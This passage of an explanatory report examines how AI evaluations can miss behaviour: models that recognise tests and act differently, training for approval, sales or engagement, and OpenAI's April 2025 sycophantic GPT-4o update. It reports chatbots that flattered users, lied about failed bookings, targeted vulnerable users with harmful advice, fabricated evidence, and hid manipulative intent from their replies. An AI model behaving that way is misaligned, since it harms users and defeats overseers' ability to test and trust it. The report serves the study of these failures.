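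All these calculations assume that the sample can include whatever triggers the behavior. If an assistant behaves differently only when a user has mentioned living alone several messages earlier, a suite of single prompts can't reveal the difference. The share of prompts that trigger the behavior is 0%, so the probability of detecting it, 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, is zero for every n.

Alt's experiment shows how much a model's behavior can change with the setting. Each task paired a harmless instruction with a hidden hazard, such as putting away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. In every setting, the model had the information it needed to spot the hazard. When asked in chat what a robot should do, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the hazardous action in 2% of episodes, about the same rate as the two GPT models. When the models controlled a simulated robot arm, DeepSeek's rate was 80%, while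 the GPT models' rates were at or below 10%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate ranged from 11% to 31% across the settings, so it looked less safe than DeepSeek in chat but much safer in the simulator.

The study is small, with 110 episodes per model in most settings, but a jump from 2% to 80% is far too large to be sampling noise. Across all models and settings, the model's output or reasoning had flagged the hazard beforehand in 73% of the unsafe episodes, so failure to recognize the hazard doesn't explain most of them. The tasks were simulated, and results may differ in real kitchens or laboratories.

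### Models that recognize a test

A test can itself be a cue if a model can tell it from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently, the test doesn't measure how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real conversations but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 80% of test prompts. Its measured failure rate will be 20% × 4% = 0.8%, so it will pass a test that allows 1%. A larger test suite would only measure the 0.8% more precisely.

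Current models can tell evaluations from real use to a considerable degree. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and in each of the three families of closed models the newest did best. Because the models were asked directly, Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what they would recognize unprompted. The choice of transcripts also affects the result. All the models tested for this rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use, regardless of which company made the model doing the rating.

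Models' answers seldom mention being tested, although the rate varies widely. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three answers to each. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign of awareness. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

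However, a model may recognize a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from real ones by reading the six models' internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each network. That signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a similar result from Anthropic, which used a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. On 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the method detected awareness of being tested in more than 5% of cases. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never said it was being tested. Since the method also flagged about 4% of real conversations, a rate barely above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

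The evidence on whether models act differently when they are aware of being evaluated is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organization Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that suppressing this awareness made covert harmful behavior more common and adding it made that behavior less common. These experiments changed awareness directly, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation.

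Other researchers found little difference. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models' compliance under different beliefs about oversight and found a gap of more than one percentage point in only five. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' behavior changed little when the models said they were being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), stated awareness stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models and didn't explain the behavioral gap under study.

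These results are compatible if only some models act on awareness, and mainly in certain scenarios. That fits a 2026 finding by Nayan and colleagues, also reported in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A buyer therefore can't infer much about one model from an average over 25. Tests could also exaggerate the danger, since, as Li and colleagues point out, a model might behave worse in a simulation because it infers that its actions have no consequences. Some testers already treat awareness as disqualifying. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model stated so often that it was being tested.

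### What better tests can fix

Larger samples reduce sampling error, and testers can sometimes extrapolate beyond them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each prompt in a small test set is to elicit a behavior, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to the billions of queries that a deployed model receives. The forecast depends on the test prompts resembling future use. Developers can make them more similar by drawing prompts from past conversations or running a small beta test.

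Long conversations with realistic simulated users can reveal failures that build up over many replies, and cues that no single prompt contains. But Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues that weak hints of a test can add up over an interaction until a model can reliably switch its behavior. Testers therefore have to make long scenarios convincing. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two routine tasks before it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, when models act as agents, a plausible task mattered more than a realistic scenario.

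Developers can also train the model to rely less on such hints. Santos-Grueiro tried this on open models with deliberately built-in faults and reduced the misbehavior without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. In some cases, however, the hints remained readable inside the model after its behavior improved, so the training offers no guarantee.

Testers can also record more than violations. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a robot controller that only switches its motors fully on or fully off. It matches conventional controllers on the standard task score, but it could damage a physical machine, and anyone who looked at its actions would see the difference. For A and B, testers could similarly count how often each assistant suggests calling a friend and how often it invites the user to keep talking. A few hundred conversations with lonely users would expose a large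 difference, though they would not show how many of those users stopped calling their friends.

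## What happens when language models are trained for approval, sales or engagement?

Language models trained for approval, sales or engagement usually get better at whatever the training rewards, and they often become more flattering or less truthful. Researchers have tested this by training a model on a chosen reward and comparing it with the original model or one trained on a different reward. Most of these experiments use small models and simulated people. The effects were milder in the few experiments with real users.

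### Approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing whether an evaluation can detect a change of objective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from its users and then evaluated it on public benchmarks.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on both groups, and the updated version then held the next round of conversations. Training went on until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations took place in four settings:

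| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs | Support for giving in to it | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, and only the chatbot can see the error | A reply that doesn't mention the error | To claim that the booking went through, or to cast doubt on the trip |
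| Advice: an undecided user asks about trying something risky | Advice after which the user tried it and had a good time | To leave out the risks |
| Politics: a user reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it.

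In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues then mixed in users who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice. It told them apart by a short profile that came with each conversation. In one comparison, two versions of a user had otherwise identical histories and messages, but one profile said he tended to treat the therapist's words as absolute truth, and the other said he was willing to examine how addiction affected his family. The chatbot recommended methamphetamine to the first and argued against it to the second.

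In a variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favorite color, which doesn't suggest vulnerability, and the chatbot still learned to encourage the people who liked red. In another variant, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could learn about a user only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% with the others.

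Williams and colleagues next ran the trained models on three public benchmarks. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when it gets a hint about what the user believes. The second measures whether a model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a math solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work. The third measures how often a model completes a sentence with toxic language. Scores often didn't change, even for models trained only with users who rewarded bad behavior. When 2% of the training users rewarded bad behavior, the trained model's scores didn't differ from the original model's.

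The chatbot's behavior carried over to new topics and sometimes to entirely different settings. A model trained only to give advice also lied about bookings. This makes it less likely that the benchmarks missed the behavior because the chatbot had learned tricks that worked only in its training scenarios. A likelier explanation is that the benchmarks included nobody like the users it had learned to exploit. They were also built to measure sycophancy and toxicity, not manipulation, so the result is a reason not to rely on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that every test would have failed. A language model that judged conversations from the training scenarios detected most of the harm in therapy and politics, though it often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. Only someone with access to the training scenarios could run that check.

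Williams and colleagues mixed public safety data into every round of training, in some runs as much as 75% of the training data. The therapy chatbot remained about as harmful, but its benchmark scores improved, which made the benchmarks more misleading. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of their plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Written reasoning was more revealing than the benchmarks. When the researchers had a trained therapy model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. But the scratchpad also quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, which the model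 didn't state in its replies.

Much of the experimental setup is artificial. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards in the advice setting were unrealistic. They also compared each model mainly with the version before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can weaken safety training whatever the reward. But weakened safety training wouldn't explain why the chatbot gave two groups opposite advice, matching what each group rewarded. That pattern is strong evidence that the reward caused the behavior.

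Real people also reward flattery, although the effects are smaller. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. They had used those ratings to fine-tune two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one on everyone's ratings and one that also adapted to each person. Participants talked to these two models, the original, and a version that received a description of the user, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the fine-tuned versions 4.3 and 5.8 points above the original.

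A language model scored the conversations on a ten-point scale, and fine-tuning raised the scores for sycophancy by 0.5 points and for relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences with the user, by 0.6. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. They rewarded specific, tailored answers more than twice as strongly as sycophancy, and fine-tuning had increased those too, so people who preferred the new models were getting something useful as well as flattery. Each conversation lasted only a few minutes, so the study can't show whether the added sycophancy and relationship-seeking harmed anyone.

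Training on people's preferences doesn't have to increase sycophancy this much. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a modified method on three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both methods produced the same gains on tests of reasoning and mathematics, but the modified one kept sycophancy close to its original level. A direct test of sycophancy distinguishes the two versions, which look equivalent on the reasoning and math scores alone. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning for sycophancy did not increase misalignment.

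### Sales and votes

A company that uses a language model to write advertisements cares more about sales than about whether the user is pleased. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them.

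El and Zou tried two training methods. One fine-tuned the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of each message. With the second method, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions, where 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages per task for misleading or harmful content:

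| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |
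| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |

The prompts told the models to stay truthful, and violations of that instruction could be subtle. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

If a regulator allowed disinformation in up to 5% of posts, the test results would not show how training had changed Qwen or Llama. Both versions of Qwen would pass, although training nearly tripled its disinformation rate, and both versions of Llama would fail, although training lowered its rate.

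Several of these changes sound larger than they are because they are given as relative increases. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. If the messages were independent samples, Qwen's rise in disinformation on social media would be far outside sampling error, Llama's would be just outside it, and each of the other eight changes, taken alone, would be within it. The standard deviations El and Zou report come from grading the same messages three times, so they don't measure how much a new set of messages would differ.

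The paper's headline figures also need careful reading, because some combine results from different trained models. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from separate training runs of Llama. The run that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism, so only the social media figures come from a single trained model.

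El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, whose members had demographic profiles instead of life stories. Across both models and both training methods, the problems in the table increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience, but in 13 of 20 with the second. With the second audience, election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Misrepresentation and populism rose in all 16 of their comparisons across the two audiences, so those results look the most dependable, even though the individual changes are small.

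The gain in sales carried over to real people. In 925 comparisons, participants picked the trained Llama's product description 520 times, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. The comparisons tested only persuasiveness, not whether real buyers would tolerate invented details. El and Zou suggest that people who can look up the facts might punish the inventions.

There was no comparison model fine-tuned for as long on a neutral reward, so fine-tuning itself might account for some of the changes. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, get closer to isolating the reward. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A larger Qwen model played a juror who reported the probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The prosecutor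 had a fixed list of evidence, so a grader could count any factual claim that went beyond it as a fabrication. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

reward = (final probability − initial probability) − λ × (number of kinds of forbidden tactic)

The forbidden tactics included fabrication, threats and pressuring the juror to change their mind. With λ = 0, training rewarded only persuasion. Over 100 training steps, a model acting as a prosecutor went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six when facing a skeptical juror. This juror's probability started at 10%. The smaller of the two main models raised it by 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterward. After training, that model also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks it had not been trained on.

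With λ = 0.3, the use of forbidden tactics fell by more than half in both models, but their persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. Models trained without the penalty, but with the forbidden tactics listed in the prompt, soon returned to those tactics, even when their written reasoning acknowledged the ban. Honest argument could work too, since logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in the juror's probability, but without the penalty, models were rewarded for persuasion whether or not it was honest.

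The comparison is imperfect because the penalized models trained for twice as many steps. The same language model also served as juror, penalty judge and final grader, so some of the improvement could come from learning which tactics it fails to detect.

Wei and colleagues also gave some models extra training in recognizing fabricated evidence. These models became almost perfect at it but still used forbidden tactics about as often as models without the extra training. The penalized models behaved much better, even though they had barely improved at recognizing fabrications. A test of how well models spot false claims would therefore have ranked the worse-behaved group higher.

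### Engagement

Engagement is the only one of these rewards for which a company has published a large comparison of several targets on real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The experiments left the underlying model, GPT-J 6B, unchanged. It wrote four possible replies for each message, and a small reward model chose the one to send. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats this kind of selection as optimization that gets stronger as the number of candidates grows. At Chai, choosing from eight replies instead of four made conversations about 7% longer.

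The researchers trained three reward models on different targets. They assigned each one to a separate group of new users, and compared the groups over 30 days with users who had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
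| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Users asked for a different reply about equally often with all three systems. But the system that produced the longest conversations had the fewest users return a month later. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the first two rows is fairly clear, while the gap between the last two could be chance. OpenAI's distinction between time spent and return visits therefore matters in practice, because a developer who promises not to optimize for one could still be optimizing for the other.

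The experiment is good evidence that the choice of target changed what users did, because the groups were separate and used the same underlying model. It provides no evidence about whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues regarded engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot and reported no measure of loneliness, dependence or harmful advice.

Training for approval can work against engagement. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, it became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai's first reward model selected replies that kept conversations going, while Meta's heart predictor favored replies that brought them to a close. There is no reason for a safety suite to count either tendency as a violation.

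A reward can affect some kinds of conversation more than others. In the Meta experiment, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart predictor also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely reward a chatbot for turning them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of its training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

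### Would the results hold for real products?

Simulated users are the most obvious weakness, which Kirk and colleagues tested. They had GPT-4o repeat the experiment as each participant, using that person's profile and stated values. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants. But they chose the same favorite as the person they imitated only 32% of the time, when guessing would achieve 25%. Giving GPT-4o the person's actual conversations raised this to 40%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

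Simulated audiences may therefore be good enough to show which way a reward pushes a model on average, as El and Zou's check with real buyers also suggests, but they're much less reliable about particular people. This matters most for the finding about the 2%, where a model singled out individuals. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can find users who reward harmful advice, if they exist and leave some trace in the conversation, but not how many real users would reward it. Simulation can also understate the problem. GPT-4o's simulated users valued relationship-seeking less than the real participants did, so a developer who tested only on them could underestimate its appeal.

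Most of the models were also much smaller than today's leading systems. Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version, so the effect isn't limited to one small model. But in the preference-training comparison, sycophancy rose less in the largest model than in the smaller ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training for persuasion can make models substantially more persuasive. It also suggests that using a reward model to choose among replies may have less effect on leading models, because their replies vary less.

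Larger models are affected too. Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5, running a simulated business, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. The test shows how a leading model behaved when it had a commercial goal, but it doesn't show what a particular reward had taught the model. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is better evidence that approval signals can affect a large commercial product.

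Language models also did most of the grading. El and Zou had people check 100 of GPT-4o's labels and found good agreement on most problems, but GPT-4o had missed four of the ten messages that people considered unsafe encouragement. Kirk and colleagues checked that their grader gave similar scores when run again, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Such grading errors make the exact rates doubtful, but they are less likely to explain large changes in the same grader's scores, such as the rise from one fabricated claim to six.

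Developers can start from the same model, change the reward, and get systems that treat people differently but score alike on a plausible test. One sound example is enough to show this, even without realistic users or exact rates, and Williams and colleagues provide one. The experiments with real people also show that rewarding approval can increase flattery, and that different engagement targets change how long people talk and how many return. But the evidence doesn't support a general rule that commercial training makes models worse. Llama's disinformation fell, and Wei and colleagues reduced the harm considerably by changing the reward.

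None of these studies compares anything like assistants A and B. They compare a model trained for approval, sales or engagement with the original model, or with a version that has a different short-term target or a penalty. None includes a counterpart trained on whether users were better off weeks later. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) sketches how a developer might begin to train one, using the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. A simple reward could score whether each reply helps the user live with the uncertainty instead of settling it too soon. A more complex reward would use a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how the user will eventually fare. To train that model, the developer would first have to follow real users long enough to observe those outcomes.

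## Why did ChatGPT's tests miss the sycophantic update of April 2025?

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tested for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the new model felt off, but the company gave more weight to users who had tried it and liked it. OpenAI later described both the training change and the review that followed.

### From a new reward to a rollback

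In the year after adding GPT-4o to ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model. For each update, engineers test many small changes to training separately and then combine them in one model. The changes in the April update concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

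OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented ones show how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user approval. If approval has 20% of the weight, the flattering reply's total is lower by 0.06:

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06

When approval has 25% of the weight, the flattering answer still scores 0.025 lower. At 30%, it scores 0.01 higher, so training starts to favor flattery. Starting from 20%, two changes that each move five percentage points of weight to approval would therefore pass if engineers tested them separately but fail if they tested them together.

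The updated model generally did well on offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to test math, coding, personality and general usefulness. The small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI, some of them were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company was researching emotional reliance but hadn't made it part of launch review. It chose to launch the update rather than hold it back on the testers' impressions alone.

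The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. The withdrawn model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

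### What employees told the New York Times

In its account, OpenAI doesn't say which measures of use favored the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, partly answers this. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, later known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four unnamed employees.

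All the finalists had done well on the safety evaluations, so the final choice depended on something else. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add, without naming a source, that daily and weekly return rates had become "an important measuring stick" by April 2025. OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns", which is consistent with the employees' version but vaguer. The company confirms that it launched the update because of positive signals from users. It is reasonable to infer from the reporting that return visits were among the decisive signals, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

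The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had named the problem before the release, whereas OpenAI describes only vague unease. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing.

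The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y". OpenAI kept GG to preserve that version's gains in math, science and coding.

### A reward, a launch metric and a safety review

The new reward signal changed what training encouraged, and the A/B test was a poor check on that change because it, like the signal, counted thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it in a trial, whether or not its answers have become more useful, so anyone who knew about the new signal had reason to discount the result.

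Return visits have a different weakness, since someone who comes back every day because the chatbot confirms a delusion raises the return rate as much as someone who comes back for good explanations. Such users are also too rare to change the rate much. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if an update drove all of them away, the return rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points.

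OpenAI already had some reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more. The safety researchers thought of encouraging users to take breaks during very long sessions. According to three employees, some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the break idea made no progress for months.

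In its safety review, OpenAI mainly tested for harms other than sycophancy. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone who asks for help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception too, but mostly to track progress, not to stop releases. When a user asks for an opinion on a bad business idea and the model praises it, the user isn't malicious and the answer contains no dangerous information.

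HH was the default for only a few days, so it is hard to say how much harm HH itself did. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. But the reporters don't tie these crises to HH, and without a comparison group they can't show how many would have happened anyway.

### Would a sycophancy test have been enough?

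One explanation is that OpenAI lacked the right test. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, partly takes this view in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, saying the company "hadn't run the right tests" and should have had some for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's own written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have tested for it without settling any new question about how a chatbot should behave.

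The best evidence for this explanation is that users complained almost immediately, which suggests that the flattery was common in ordinary conversations and easy to provoke. OpenAI would probably have found it by scoring a few hundred realistic conversations for flattery and comparing the results with the previous version's. HH's flattery, unlike a difference in objectives, was plainly visible in its output.

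Adler also asks what a sycophancy test would have shown, but OpenAI hasn't published a score for HH that would answer this. The result would have depended on which model HH was compared with and on the pass mark. GG was already sycophantic, so HH might have passed if it only had to be at most slightly worse than GG. Having a test also doesn't guarantee a candid model. Techzine (2025) reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic's models were also regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions.

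The other explanation is that the first warning was the new reward, which came before the flattering answers. Researchers had described the risk years earlier. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term sycophancy for a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, and thumbs-up ratings record approval. OpenAI knew it was adding this signal before the new model produced any answers, so a reviewer could have asked then what the signal might encourage and requested a sycophancy test.

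But a general warning about user ratings does not predict which updates will fail. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so someone who objected to every use of ratings would have raised many false alarms. OpenAI was cautious about the cause, saying that each of the combined changes "may have played a part". The Times is firmer, reporting that the company's teams traced the problem to the weight given to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes training the same update again without the new signal, which would settle the matter.

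GG was too flattering before the April update added its ratings signal, which further complicates this explanation. Earlier versions may have used ratings in some other way, since OpenAI first described learning from them as part of its general method. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that the company appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time. Without GG's training records, outsiders can't tell whether ratings caused its flattery too.

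The record suggests that OpenAI's formal evaluations missed the behavior mainly because none of them tested for sycophancy. The reward change was an earlier clue about which test to run, and a reason to distrust the A/B results. Neither the missing test nor the reward change explains the decision to launch, because OpenAI had evidence from people who had used the model and overruled it. Willison calls that the biggest miss, and *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), an academic blog post, also identifies the low priority OpenAI gave to its experts' impressions as the mistake. A sycophancy score would have helped only if OpenAI had given it more weight than the test users' enthusiasm.

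### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review and to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates. In training, it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By August, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. That would bring it closer to assistant A's developer, but it didn't publish the new measures or their weights.

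OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first detailed sycophancy results. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In the offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 months after the rollback, nearly three times the 0.052 scored by GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

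These results show that OpenAI could measure the behavior and reduce it. But the card doesn't specify whether OpenAI used separate graders for training and testing. If the same grader supplied the reward and scored the tests, the results are less independent of training than they look. A drop in real conversations is more persuasive than a drop on a fixed set of prompts, but it still depends on the grader's accuracy.

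In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows what happened at the next launch. The scores give the share of responses that broke no policy in deliberately difficult conversations:

| Chat model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
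|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.883 | 0.945 |

The failure rate on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5% between October and November. A/B tests also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. The new test had detected a problem, but OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant anyway and said it was investigating. In OpenAI's defense, the model still did far better than the August version, and the test conversations are much harder than ordinary ones. OpenAI reported better scores for GPT-5.2.

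A similar conflict arose in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update to ChatGPT's default models, describes tests with simulated users whose messages changed in response to the model's answers. In the self-harm test, the new GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 9.9% of its messages, a statistically significant increase from 3.3% for the model it replaced. Online experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses about self-harm, so OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI again relied on the online results, but this time they measured undesirable responses instead of how much users liked the model. The card includes scores for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy.

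OpenAI's stated rules now cover some of assistant B's behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, and it reported separate emotional reliance tests for users under 18. A test based on that rule could count some of B's invitations to keep talking as violations, though mild ones might still pass.

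Increasing ChatGPT's use remained a business goal. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. Neither the reporting nor the company's documents connect that release to the goal.

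Some users had also grown attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, and some of them protested that its replacement was cold (Fortune, 2026). Their loyalty would count in GPT-4o's favor in any comparison based on return visits.

Outsiders still don't know how much weight OpenAI gives to user loyalty when it chooses a model. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

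## What do social media experiments show about ranking by different objectives?

Researchers can reorder a social media feed, whereas few outsiders can retrain a commercial chatbot on a new objective. A feed's algorithm selects from posts that other people have written, so an experimenter can keep the posts and content rules the same and change only the ranking objective. Several teams have done something close to this with thousands of real users. They found that the ranking objective clearly changes what people see, but has smaller and less consistent effects on what they think.

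### The same five posts in two orders

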